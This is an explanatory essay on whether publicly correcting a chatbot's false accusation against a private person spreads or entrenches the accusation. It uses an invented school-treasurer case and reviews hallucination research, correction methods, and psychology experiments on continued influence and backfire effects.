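# When correcting an AI model's false claim about a person spreads or strengthens the claim

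## How a correction can add to the harm, and how to measure it

Chatbots built on large language models sometimes falsely accuse real people of crimes or misconduct. A correction here means any message, from anyone, that an earlier claim was false. It usually has to mention the claim, so people who never saw the accusation can learn of it from the correction. Those who did see it may accept that it was false but still think badly of the person. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, mostly with news reports, fact-checks and fictional characters rather than with chatbots.

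In an invented case, a parent asks a chatbot about Dana Reed, the treasurer of a primary school, and the answer falsely states that Reed has a conviction for theft. Reed hears about the answer and complains, and the company corrects the claim. Whether Reed ends up better off than if the company had done nothing depends on who reads the correction and how it affects their opinion of Reed.

### Why a language model invents a conviction

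The chatbot need not have drawn on a faulty record. A language model learns which strings of words are likely from a very large amount of text, and it generates new text from those likelihoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why this goes wrong for obscure facts about individuals. Such facts follow no pattern, so a thousand other people's birthdays don't help a model work out the next one. Where the training text contains a fact once or not at all, the model has little basis for telling the true version from the many plausible false ones. By their analysis, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. When they asked one open model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different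 wrong dates in three attempts.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most of the tests developers use give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Training on human ratings can also encourage guessing, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), since raters may like an answer that sounds plausible even if it is inaccurate. None of this work is about accusations, but a criminal record is the same sort of fact as a birthday. Little text exists about a given school treasurer, while there are presumably news stories that pair treasurers with missing money, so a model that guesses about a treasurer can produce a fluent but false claim of theft.

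*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and concludes that the practical target is to manage and disclose such errors rather than eliminate them. The proof matters less for Reed's purposes than it seems to, because a model that answered "I don't know" to every question about private individuals would fail to match the truth and would never accuse them. However, companies sell chatbots that do answer such questions, so some false accusations will reach users, and somebody will have to correct them.

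### Four ways to correct it

The easiest correction is a statement in the conversation. The parent objects, and the chatbot replies that it has no evidence of any conviction. Only that parent, who has already read the accusation, sees the reply, so the correction exposes nobody new to the claim. It also doesn't help the next parent who asks, because the model hasn't changed.

A company can instead write a standing notice, or a canned clarification that appears whenever someone asks about Reed: "This chatbot has wrongly stated that Dana Reed has a conviction for theft." Researchers would call this text a retraction, a correction that withdraws a claim without offering another account to replace it. It reaches everyone who looks Reed up, including parents who only wanted to know where to send the money for a school trip.

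A name filter avoids repeating the accusation. It is a rule outside the model that stops or replaces an answer when a listed name appears. A user who asks about Reed gets an error message or a refusal with no mention of theft, but may well notice that the chatbot cannot discuss this treasurer.

The company can also change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Some methods of doing this, called unlearning, aim to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain data. But they can leave an unlearning trace, a detectable difference in behaviour from which people outside the company can tell what the developers made the model forget or avoid.

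### Four kinds of amplification

People who warn that a correction will "amplify" an accusation may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A correction may expose more people to the claim. Suppose forty parents saw the false answer and two thousand later read the notice. Most of the people who now connect Reed with theft do so because of the notice. This is first exposure through correction, which means learning of a false claim only because a correction mentions it. It can happen even if all two thousand readers believe the notice.

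The familiar name for unwanted attention of this sort is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress or remove information draws more attention to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her Malibu house, one of thousands in an online archive of the California coast. Before the suit the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers, and within a month of the publicity it had more than 420,000, by the count of Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*. Her lawyer's main complaint, as Ladron De Guevara reported in *Streisand’s invasion of privacy lawsuit washes up*, was that the site put her name to the house while other owners stayed anonymous. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt coined the term in January 2005, in a post about a beach resort that objected to seeing its name on a website of urinal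 photographs, *Since When Is It Illegal To Just Mention A Trademark Online?*

The Streisand case is an imperfect guide to Reed's. The photograph was genuine, so the downloads measure attention but not false belief, and Streisand was famous. Jansen and Martin also point out that most acts of censorship provoke no backlash; people remember the exceptions because they are surprising.

A correction can also strengthen belief in the claim. A parent who reads the notice may become more inclined to think that Reed stole something, perhaps because the idea is now familiar or because an official denial looks suspicious. This effect on a reader doesn't depend on how many other people read the notice.

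Third, readers may reject the accusation but still think worse of Reed. A parent may be quite sure there was no theft and still want someone else to hold the cash box. Person impression, how favourably someone judges a person, is distinct from belief in any particular claim, so researchers have to measure it separately. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, did so with a fictional man called John. In one experiment, participants read that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and some of them later read a retraction. All of them rated John on an 11-item likability scale, with items such as "This person is warm", and then answered questions designed to detect reasoning that still relied on the affair. Psychologists use the term "innuendo effect" for cases where a mere question, hint or denial linking a person to wrongdoing lowers people's judgment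 of that person.

Blocking answers about a person can also harm them. Someone who gets full answers about the head teacher and the caretaker, but an error message about Reed, the treasurer, may conclude that Reed has something to hide. According to *exploring the streisand effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suppression is a good signal that the suppressed information is worth knowing. In Reed's case the suppressed claim is false, but the user can't tell that and may imagine something worse than theft.

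### Comparing four groups

If people think poorly of Reed after reading the notice, the cause might be the accusation, the notice, or a general wariness of people who handle other people's money. To separate these causes, a researcher needs four groups of similar people who all read the same short profile of Reed and differ only in what they read with it. The scores below are invented. Belief runs from 0 (Reed certainly did not steal) to 10 (Reed certainly did), and trust from 0 to 10.

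| Group | What they read besides the profile | Belief in the theft | Trust in Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Claim only | The accusation | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Claim plus correction | The accusation, then the notice | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Correction only | The notice | 2.5 | 6.0 |

The no-claim group scores above zero because people give some credence to almost any unflattering possibility. Real baselines can be much higher. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) used all four groups in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* to test little-known claims presented as social media posts. In their first experiment, people who had seen neither the false claims nor the fact-checks averaged 5.06 out of 10 on questions measuring how closely their reasoning matched those claims. Without that group, a score of 5 after a correction would have looked like serious damage.

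The continued influence effect is how much a false claim still affects people's judgments after a correction, compared with people who never encountered the claim. In the table, it is the claim-plus-correction score minus the no-claim score, 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 points of belief, so the accusation still does Reed some harm after the company has withdrawn it.

A backfire effect occurs when a correction leaves people believing the false claim more than they would have without the correction. For people who have already seen the accusation, the test compares the group shown the claim and the correction, which scored 3.5 for belief, with the group shown only the claim, which scored 6.0. The difference is 3.5 − 6.0 = −2.5, so the correction lowered belief. It would have backfired if the first group had scored above 6.0.

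For people who hear of the accusation only from the notice, the comparison is between correction only and no claim, which gives 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5. This is the effect of first exposure through correction. Ecker and colleagues also call a rise here a backfire effect, and it fits the definition, but it concerns different readers from the previous comparison. A notice can help everyone who saw the accusation while slightly misleading everyone who did not. In the invented figures, the newcomers' trust in Reed is 6.0, compared with 7.0 for people who saw no claim. Hardly any of the newcomers think Reed is a thief, yet they are warier of Reed than they would have been without the notice.

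A correction that only partly works is therefore different from one that makes things worse, and the same numbers can support the first finding while contradicting the second. The accusation raised belief by 4.0 points, and the notice lowered it by 2.5, leaving an increase of 1.5. That could be called a failed correction, but Reed would be much worse off without it. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review chapter, also distinguishes partly effective corrections from those that strengthen the original belief. If a correction works only in part, the company should look for a better one, but if it backfires, the company should not have issued it.

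Studies sometimes use different baselines, which can change the size of an effect even when the data are the same. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) gave each reader four news stories, one in each condition. One story was about a footballer left out of a match, and its correction denied that a failed drug test was the reason. To measure continued influence, they compared claim plus correction with correction only, so both sets of readers had seen a denial. For Reed, this method gives 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0, whereas the definition above gives 1.5. Other designs leave out a group. Mickelberg and colleagues had neutral, accusation and retraction groups but no correction-only group, so their design can test whether a withdrawn accusation still affects people's judgments, but not how a denial affects people who had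 never heard the accusation.

The same design can also test a name filter. The researcher replaces the notice with the blocked answer, so the "correction only" group sees only a refusal to discuss Reed.

### Choosing the questions

Asking "How likely is it that Dana Reed stole money?" tells the no-claim group about the accusation, so the group can no longer serve as a baseline. Ecker and colleagues dealt with this by first asking indirect questions that do not repeat the claim but that believers and disbelievers would answer differently. For Reed, one such question might be whether the school should require a second signature on every cheque.

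If an open question asks readers to describe Reed in their own words, almost nobody in the no-claim group will mention theft, so the baseline is near zero and any mention in the other groups raises the score. Prike and colleagues warn that written answers can therefore produce false alarms, and can also miss real effects because people write little. Relying on one rating question is also risky. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* notes that single-item measures are often unreliable and that earlier research has linked their use to apparent backfire effects.

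People tend to forget the details of a correction before the claim stops feeling familiar. Testing readers only on the day they see the correction can therefore overstate its benefit, which may be gone a week later.

### From scores to people

The scores describe an average reader, but Reed's reputation also depends on how many readers there are. If the notice reaches the forty parents who saw the accusation, it removes 40 × 2.5 = 100 points of belief. Each newcomer adds 0.5, so two hundred newcomers cancel that gain, and two thousand add ten times as much belief as the notice removed. Adding up points across people is crude, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the size of the first-exposure effect. If that effect is zero, newcomers don't raise total belief, although more people will know that the accusation exists. Ecker and colleagues found a rise of about a third of a point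 in their first experiment and none when they repeated it.

That calculation also assumes that newcomers would have heard nothing without the notice, which is doubtful when the source is a chatbot. Some of them would have asked about Reed and received the false accusation itself. If that happened to a share *p* of them, their average belief would be 2.0 + 4.0*p* without the notice, against 2.5 with it. The two are equal when *p* is one in eight. Above that share, the notice lowers average belief even among people who had never heard the accusation. If the measure is trust instead of belief, the threshold rises to two in seven, using the same invented scores.

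## Theories of why a denial can carry the accusation with it

In the invented scores, parents who had read the accusation against Dana Reed still partly believed it after the notice, and parents who had never heard it became slightly suspicious of her. Psychologists have five main explanations for how a clear denial can have these effects. More than one could apply to the same reader, but they imply different advice about what the notice should say.

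### A gap in the story

According to the model-updating account, people who read about an event build a mental model of what happened and what caused it. If a false claim supplies the cause, retracting it leaves the event unexplained. Under this theory, as described in *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022), people keep using the false claim because they prefer a coherent but inaccurate model to an accurate but incomplete one.

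The standard test is the warehouse-fire task from Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988). Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave 61 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. One message says a short circuit in a closet caused the fire, and the next says the closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain. Near the end, the police report that the closet was in fact empty. The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task, and answered ten questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?"

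Students who read the correction gave an average of 3.40 answers consistent with the paint and gas, while those whose booklet contained no correction gave 3.88. The difference was not statistically significant, even though 80% of those who read the correction could recall it.

In another version of the booklet, the closet was empty from the start, and the paint and gas were on sale in a shop across the street. When asked, 80% of these students remembered what the shop sold, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers that fitted paint and gas being in the warehouse. The claim persisted when it explained the fire, not merely when students had paint and gas in mind.

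If so, a better explanation should displace it. In a second experiment, with 81 students, some booklets followed the correction with news that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and emptied steel drums. This is a causal alternative, a true explanation offered in place of the false one. Students who read it gave an average of 2.60 answers in line with the paint and gas, compared with 4.14 after a bare retraction and 2.10 among students who had read only the evidence of arson. However, they still mentioned the paint or gas directly about as often as students given the bare retraction. The advantage of an alternative is less certain than these figures suggest. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) reports an online version of the task with 78 American adults. Both kinds of correction reduced reliance on the paint and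 gas, but the data did not establish that adding the arson evidence worked better than a correction alone.

How far this applies to Reed depends on whether parents have anything to explain. If money for the school trip had gone missing, a conviction for theft would explain it, and the notice would leave parents with missing money and no culprit. The company or the school would do better to add that the bank had paid the money into the wrong account, if that is what happened. But a parent who only wanted the treasurer's name has nothing to explain, so the theory predicts that the claim would have little lasting effect on them. Mickelberg and colleagues similarly suggest that a retracted claim about a person may keep affecting impressions only when it fits with other information about them, which could explain why studies of such claims disagree.

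### The accusation comes to mind and the correction does not

In the selective-retrieval account, the correction fails later, when people make a judgment. Reading the notice doesn't erase the accusation, so the parent remembers both. When someone proposes months later that Reed look after the raffle money, the word "theft" comes to mind at once. Remembering that the company withdrew the claim takes some effort, and a busy or tired parent may not do it. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes an asymmetry that makes this worse. People can remember a false claim without its correction, but remembering the correction brings back the claim.

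Most of the warehouse students remembered the correction, which is an obvious objection to the retrieval account. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) also notes that retracted claims keep their influence even when people remember the retraction well. A defender can answer that recalling a correction when asked about corrections is different from thinking of it when asked about explosions. That seems right to a point, but it makes the account hard to refute, because almost any failed correction could then count as a failure of retrieval.

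Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested whether people weigh a source's credibility while reading a statement or when they later retrieve it. Their 435 participants read a report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. The report blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals and later retracted the charge. Each statement came from either a journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned who the source was just before reading the statement, and others learned it afterwards but before they judged the company. If people decide what to trust at retrieval, the late information should have helped them discount the bloggers. Only the early information made a difference, which suggests that credibility has its effect during reading. But even with early information, the measure of participants' mental models accounted for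 only part of the retracting source's effect, so model updating did not explain everything.

Another experiment counts against the model-updating account. Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, had some people change rooms between reading a claim and reading its retraction. People find it harder to connect information across a change of place, so the move should have weakened the retraction if that account is right. Moving between real rooms had no effect, and people who moved between virtual rooms relied on the false claim less. Sanderson and colleagues think this fits the retrieval account better, if the move made the retraction easier to recall. They also report that one brain-imaging study found that the problem arose when people read the retraction, while a follow-up found that it arose during retrieval.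 The evidence doesn't yet clearly favour either account, and both kinds of failure may occur.

### "Not guilty" or "innocent"

*"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"* (Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, 2004) compares two models of how people understand the word "not". On the schema-plus-tag model, a reader of "Tom is not guilty" first thinks of Tom as guilty, along with whatever else guilt brings to mind, and then attaches a mental "not". The reader understands the sentence at the time, but because the "not" is stored separately, it can be forgotten later, leaving "Tom is guilty". On the fusion model, the reader converts the sentence into "Tom is innocent" and thinks of things associated with innocence, so there is no separate "not" to forget.

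Mayo and colleagues argue that people use both methods, and that which one they use depends on whether an opposite comes easily to mind. In *The Post-verbal Effect of Negators in Mongolian Contradictory Negations*, readers of sentences like "the window is not open" already had the closed window in mind a quarter of a second later. Denials of particular acts rarely have such an opposite. Mayo and colleagues give the example of "John did not harass the secretary", which has no positive equivalent, and warn that people may later remember John as the harasser. Their experiments, though, used personality traits rather than accusations.

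"Dana Reed did not steal" has the same problem, but "Dana Reed has no conviction" means nearly the same as "Dana Reed has a clean record", so a notice could use the clean-record wording. The company would first have to check Reed's record, because a chatbot's lack of evidence for a conviction does not show that the record is clean.

Rewording a denial to avoid the word "not" may do little by itself to stop people from misremembering it. In *There is no item vs. I wish there were an item*, Maciuszek, Polak and Sekulak (2019) played students a recording about a newly bought house. Some heard that it had no fireplace, and others heard the owner wish for one. A week later, students who had heard denials wrongly marked an average of 2.93 of six absent items as present, and those who had heard wishes marked 2.88. Maciuszek and colleagues suggest that people remember the item and forget what the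 speaker said about it, whatever the grammar. However, the group that heard wishes also marked more of the items that the recording had never mentioned (2.54 against 2.15), so general guessing may account for more of its errors. There is also evidence that denying something can inhibit memory of it (Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal, 2014), which would not be expected if people simply remembered the item and forgot the denial.

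### A claim that sounds familiar

People tend to judge a statement true if it is easy to take in, and a statement becomes easier to take in each time they meet it. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* explains that a correction that repeats a false claim can therefore make the claim more familiar and more believable. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* adds that people can recognise a claim without remembering where they met it or whether it was true. For example, a notice might tell parents that a chatbot falsely accused Dana Reed of theft. A parent may later remember only that "Dana Reed" and "theft" came up together. If that parent never saw the chatbot's original answer, the familiarity comes entirely from the notice.

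The familiarity account overlaps with selective retrieval, because familiarity could be why an accusation comes to mind before its correction. It also predicts that the notice does some harm each time someone reads it, though the harm may appear only after the reader has forgotten the details. That would be a reason to write "This chatbot has made a false statement about Dana Reed" without mentioning theft.

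That advice has a serious problem. Connor Desai and Reimers point to earlier research in which corrections that repeated the false claim worked better than corrections that avoided it. Familiarity with the claim might still do some harm in such cases, but the benefit of repeating it is greater, probably because readers can see exactly which claim is false. A parent who had read several things about Reed would not know which of them the vaguer notice withdrew, and someone who had read nothing about him could only guess what the claim had been.

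### Why would anyone deny it?

Listeners also draw conclusions from a speaker's choice to say something. *The Implications of Corrections* (Bush, Johnson and Seifert, 1994) starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people expect a speaker to have good reason to believe a statement and to say only what is relevant. Suppose a reporter announces that a gunman on a rooftop has two hostages, and later that there are none. A listener who trusts the reporter has to explain why an honest person said both things, and may decide that the hostage story had some truth to it.

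Someone who sees only the notice about Reed can similarly reason that companies don't normally announce that a school treasurer has no conviction for theft, so somebody presumably had grounds for asking. Mayo and colleagues discuss a 1981 experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which a headline asking whether a man had links with the Mafia left as bad an impression as one asserting that he did. Readers may have thought the journalist used a question mark to avoid a libel suit. But Mayo and colleagues point out that thinking about the man and the Mafia together could have had the same effect, even if readers had no theory about the journalist's motives.

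Bush and colleagues derived two predictions about wording. Insisting on a denial should backfire, because people look for a reason why the speaker is adding emphasis without adding information. Explaining how the mistake arose should help, because it gives the original statement an innocent origin. They tried both with the warehouse fire:

| What the police message said | Average answers in line with the paint and gas |
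|---|---|
| The closet was empty | 2.16 |
| The closet was empty, and nobody had ever stored paint or gas anywhere on the premises | 3.16 |
| The closet actually held cans of coffee and soda | 1.85 |
| A truckers' strike had stopped an expected delivery of paint and gas | 1.74 |

Students who had never read about paint or gas averaged 0.70. The two explanations together did significantly better than the two denials together, but much of that gap comes from the insistent denial. The difference between the insistent and the plain denial could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The overall comparison therefore overstates the case for explaining a mistake rather than simply denying it.

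The explanation in Reed's case is at least easy to give. The notice can state that the chatbot sometimes makes up facts about people on whom it has little information, and that it did so here. This explains the accusation rather than an event such as missing money, so it is not a causal alternative like the gasoline-soaked rags. But it gives a reader new to the case a reason for the notice that has nothing to do with Reed's conduct.

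### Conclusions that outlive the claim

All five accounts concern the accusation itself, but people also draw conclusions from it. A parent who believes that Reed stole money will probably also conclude that Reed is dishonest. The notice contradicts only the claim that Reed was convicted, and a person with no conviction can still be dishonest. The parent may therefore go on believing that Reed is dishonest without realizing that the evidence for it is gone.

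van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, tested this idea with a news article about a fictional fraud, in one study with 263 American adults and another with 429 Dutch adults. In both, a correction reversed belief in the fraud more easily than the beliefs about character and likely behaviour that people had inferred from it. The Dutch study tried several formats of correction, with the same result.

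Johnson and Seifert's *Memory and Discredited Information* describes an older version of the idea, in which people draw inferences before the correction arrives and afterwards can't find and revise them all. The paper found that this can't be the whole explanation, because discredited information also affected inferences people could only have made after reading the correction. In Reed's case, some parents may therefore keep an old suspicion while others form a new one from the withdrawn claim. A notice could address the suspicion directly, for instance by adding, if true, that independent auditors have approved Reed's accounts every year.

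### What each account predicts

Some of the predictions below follow from the logic of an account and not from anything its proponents have written.

| Account | Wording that should help | Effect of delay | People who had not heard the claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model updating | A causal alternative | Little change while the gap remains | Little harm, as they never used the claim to explain anything | Claims that explain nothing persist just as strongly |
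| Selective retrieval | Memorable detail that ties the correction to the claim | Harm grows as the correction fades | Little harm at first, more later | Reminding people of the correction just before they judge makes no difference |
| Schema-plus-tag | A positive statement in place of "not" | Harm grows as people lose the "not" | The same risk as for everyone else | People remember denials equally well whether or not an opposite exists |
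| Fusion | Any denial with a ready opposite | Little change | Little harm | "Not guilty" brings guilt to mind more readily than innocence |
| Familiarity | Fewer mentions of the accusation | Harm grows as details fade | Some harm, mostly later | Repeating the accusation in a correction never raises belief, even after a delay |
| Conversational inference | A reason for the mistake, without extra insistence | Harm is immediate | Harm even if they remember the denial perfectly | A denial does equal harm when readers know that a computer picked it at random |
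| Inferred beliefs | Evidence about the person's character | Harm persists, and may be worse if the correction comes late | Little harm, as they never believed the claim | Opinions of the person recover as fully as belief in the claim |

The theories differ most in what they predict for people who first learn of the accusation from the notice. If model updating is the main problem, the company can show the notice to thousands of these people with little harm to Reed, as long as nothing at the school needs explaining. Conversational inference predicts that the notice will make some of them suspicious at once, and familiarity predicts that the suspicion will come later. Researchers could test these predictions by questioning some of the correction-only group immediately and the rest a few weeks later.

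## Experiments on people accused and then cleared

Most of the experiments behind those theories concerned events such as fires, not people's reputations. A smaller group of studies is closer to Dana Reed's situation. Researchers tell readers that a fictional person did something disgraceful, withdraw the accusation, and then ask what readers think of the person.

The results conflict. Fictional politicians remained less popular after a correction than politicians nobody had accused, but the reputation of a fictional man with no party or profession mostly recovered, as far as the researchers could tell. Readers in these studies saw the accusation before the correction, so the findings apply to the forty parents who read the chatbot's false answer, not to people who first learn of the accusation from a notice.

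### Politicians who remained less popular

*Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reported three experiments in which negative political claims kept affecting people's attitudes after being discredited, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson calls these lasting effects "belief echoes".

*Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018) describes an experiment in which one group read a news article containing a false claim about a candidate, followed by a correction. A second group read the article without the correction, and a third saw neither the claim nor the correction. The correction eliminated belief in the claim, but people who read both the claim and the correction still rated the candidate lower than the third group did.

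Thorson's dissertation, *Belief Echoes* (2013), distinguishes two ways this can happen. In an affective echo, the accusation changes how people feel about the candidate more than the correction does, and they are largely unaware of it. In a cognitive echo, people consciously reason that the claim was false but other bad things about the candidate are more likely to be true. A parent might similarly decide that the chatbot was wrong about Reed's conviction but there had probably been some trouble over money.

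Thorson concludes that belief echoes raise ethical concerns about correcting false claims in public. But the experiment gives no reason to withhold a correction from readers who have already seen the claim, because the damage it found was a continued influence effect, not a backfire effect.

Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, ran a larger test with 27 fictional candidates for the US Senate, the House and state governorships. They modelled the accusations, which included bribery, sexual harassment and electoral fraud, on false ones against real politicians. Participants read a short biography of every candidate and then two mock social media posts about each. For nine candidates, the first post made an accusation and the second refuted it. For another nine, a neutral post replaced the refutation.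 For the last nine, both posts were neutral. The candidates in each group varied between participants, so a candidate's face or biography could not produce the result.

The corrections were good by the field's standards. Each appeared to come from a reputable news source and explained how the accusation had arisen, whether from a misunderstanding or a deliberate fabrication.

The first experiment had 437 American participants and the second had 517. They rated each candidate from 0 to 100 right after reading the two posts, and again after 20 to 30 minutes of questionnaires. In the second experiment, 402 of the 517 came back two days later. The table shows how far ratings fell below those of unaccused candidates. The unit is *d*, here the average drop divided by how much that drop varied between participants.

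| When people gave the ratings | Accusation left standing | Accusation refuted | Refuted, counting only candidates whose posts people remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, at once | −1.39 | −0.56 | −0.33 |
| First experiment, same session | −0.58 | −0.27 | −0.32 |
| Second experiment, at once | −1.49 | −0.50 | −0.41 |
| Second experiment, same session | −0.57 | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Second experiment, two days later | −0.64 | −0.27 | −0.34 |

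In an early pilot with 150 people, the cleared candidates scored 52.9 out of 100 immediately after the posts, and the unaccused ones scored 62.2. Participants also had to choose between a cleared candidate and an unaccused one, and they picked the cleared one slightly less than half the time (between 46% and 48% in the pilots).

The values of *d* don't reliably show how much of the damage the refutation repaired, because the variation between participants differs from column to column. A separate analysis put the ratings on a common scale and adjusted for how much people had liked each candidate at the start. In the first experiment, an unrefuted accusation lowered immediate ratings by 0.46 on that scale and a refuted one lowered them by 0.12, so the refutation removed about three quarters of the damage. The second experiment gave nearly the same result. After two days the figures were 0.115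 and 0.045, so roughly two fifths of the damage remained after refutation. But by then even unrefuted accusations did much less damage, probably because people could no longer remember which of 27 candidates had done what.

The right-hand column of the table is relevant to the selective-retrieval account, in which people remember the accusation but not the correction. Cohen and colleagues tested whether participants could recognise which posts they had seen about each candidate. The effect remained when they counted only the candidates for whom a participant got all four answers right. Many participants had too few such candidates to be included, leaving only 218 of 517 in the second experiment. Still, forgetting the refutation can't be the main cause if people who remember it also show the effect.

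But people can remember a refutation without believing it. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work on event stories in which the continued influence effect was notably larger among people who said they didn't believe the retraction. They did not ask their own participants whether they thought the candidates were guilty, so some of the lower ratings may have come from people who remembered the refutation but doubted it.

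Some participants were also more forgiving than others. In both experiments, the immediate effect was larger among people who said they trusted their intuition about what to believe, and smaller among older people and those who knew more about how social media works. These correlations were weak, between 0.11 and 0.28. Republicans and Democrats did not differ, although Republicans were worse at telling true headlines from false ones in a separate test.

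One other study found lasting damage, in this case to someone who was not a politician. In an experiment that Mickelberg and colleagues published in 2024, people read about a hospital patient with ambiguous symptoms and a diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depressive disorder. The diagnosis still lowered their judgments of the patient after it was clearly retracted. A chatbot could invent a psychiatric diagnosis as easily as a conviction, although a diagnosis is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

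### A man whose reputation mostly recovered

Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, found no such damage to a fictitious university student. Participants read mostly neutral statements about him, such as that he had played social tennis. Some also read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument, a claim the researchers later retracted for one group. The retracted claim affected neither people's ratings of his character nor their predictions of how he would behave, even when his name came from a cultural background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence.

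Four further experiments by Mickelberg and colleagues in 2024 also found no lasting effect. Cohen and colleagues note that those experiments showed some signs of overcorrection, where the retraction did more than cancel the claim. However, participants in all four had to rate the man repeatedly as they read, and the researchers wondered whether this had drawn attention to the retraction because it came late.

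Their 2025 study therefore asked for ratings only at the end. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, supposedly from four of his acquaintances. The thirteenth statement made a damaging claim, which was different in each of the three experiments. The fifteenth added a detail that fitted the claim, such as a visit to a marriage therapist in the experiment about John's alleged affair. The nineteenth retracted the claim explicitly, with "NOT" in capitals. The losses below are in points on the likability scale, which runs from 1 to 7, and are relative to ratings from people who never read the claim.

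| Claim about John | Participants | Loss if the claim stood | Loss after the retraction | *p* for the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 301 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | 300 | 1.51 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Cut down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree | 301 | 0.69 | None (a gain of 0.08) | 0.52 |

Only the dog experiment found lasting damage that was statistically significant by the usual convention. The other two don't show that a retraction completely restores a person's reputation, because a non-significant result can be compatible with a sizeable effect as well as with none. In the affair experiment, the remaining loss had a standard error of 0.11 points, so the data fit anything from a loss of about 0.37 points to a small gain. That range includes the 0.31-point loss that counted as clear evidence of damage in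 the dog experiment.

Mickelberg and colleagues checked this with equivalence tests, which assess whether an effect is small enough to ignore, rather than whether it differs from zero, as an ordinary significance test does. They counted an effect as negligible if its standardised coefficient was between −0.1 and 0.1. The tests did not show a negligible effect in either the affair experiment or the tree experiment, on likability or on the questions about what John had done, so the researchers describe their evidence as inconclusive.

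Pooling the three experiments did not settle whether retracted claims do lasting harm. The estimated effect of the retracted claim on likability was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.09). Adding the 2024 experiments brought the estimate to −0.07 and narrowed the interval (−0.18 to 0.05). If retracted claims do lasting harm to a man like John, the average harm is probably small.

### Why the studies disagree

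Counting significant results makes the studies look further apart than they are. In both the affair and dog experiments, John's remaining loss of likability was about a fifth of the original damage. The loss was statistically significant in the dog experiment largely because the accusation of kicking a dog had initially lowered his likability twice as much as the accusation of an affair. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, about a quarter of the immediate damage remained. A clear correction that leaves a fifth or a quarter of the harm could therefore produce most of these results, whether or not the target is a politician. The tree experiment fits less well, since a remaining loss of a fifth would be at the edge of what its data allow, and the signs of overcorrection in 2024 don't fit at all.

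Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the true effect may be very small and that studies of the usual size would find it only some of the time. They recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect. Their standard error was 0.11 points, so an experiment like theirs would detect a true loss of 0.15 points only a little more than a quarter of the time. Cohen and colleagues had more participants, and each rated nine cleared candidates and nine unaccused ones. Comparing each participant's two sets of ratings removes the differences between generous and harsh raters, which makes a small effect much easier to detect.

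Sample size may not be the whole explanation. Damage may also last because people already distrust the accused person's group. Mickelberg and colleagues point out that Thorson's candidates belonged to a political party and that the hospital patient's symptoms may have evoked the stigma of mental illness, whereas John belonged to no particular group. By their account, Thorson found lasting damage only when the candidate came from the opposing party.

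Other descriptions of Thorson's results are less clear-cut. The dissertation *Belief Echoes* reports that affective echoes occurred across party lines, and that only cognitive echoes were more likely when the claim suited the reader's politics. Cohen and colleagues read the 2016 paper as showing that the effect may disappear when people both deliberate first and are judging a candidate from their own party. The candidates in Cohen and colleagues' own work carried few signs of party, and the damage was still robust. Partisan hostility is therefore not necessary for the damage, although a general distrust of politicians might have the same effect. Ecker and Rodricks gave their student a name that should have aroused suspicion, but it made no difference, which counts against the distrust explanation.

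None of these studies tested the effect of a person's role directly, by comparing politicians and ordinary people accused of the same acts. This gap matters for Reed, who is a private individual like John but holds other people's money. If suspicion of a role is enough to make the damage persist, a false claim of theft may do more lasting harm to a treasurer than to a caretaker.

The theory that a claim persists when it fits the rest of the story mostly failed to predict these results. Mickelberg and colleagues deliberately included supporting details in all seven of their experiments on John's behaviour, but only the dog experiment found lasting damage. They suggest that people resist giving up the cause of a fire because a fire must have one, but can more easily give up one explanation of a person's conduct because many others are possible. The studies of John include nothing quite like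 missing school money, which would give parents an event to explain as well as a person to judge.

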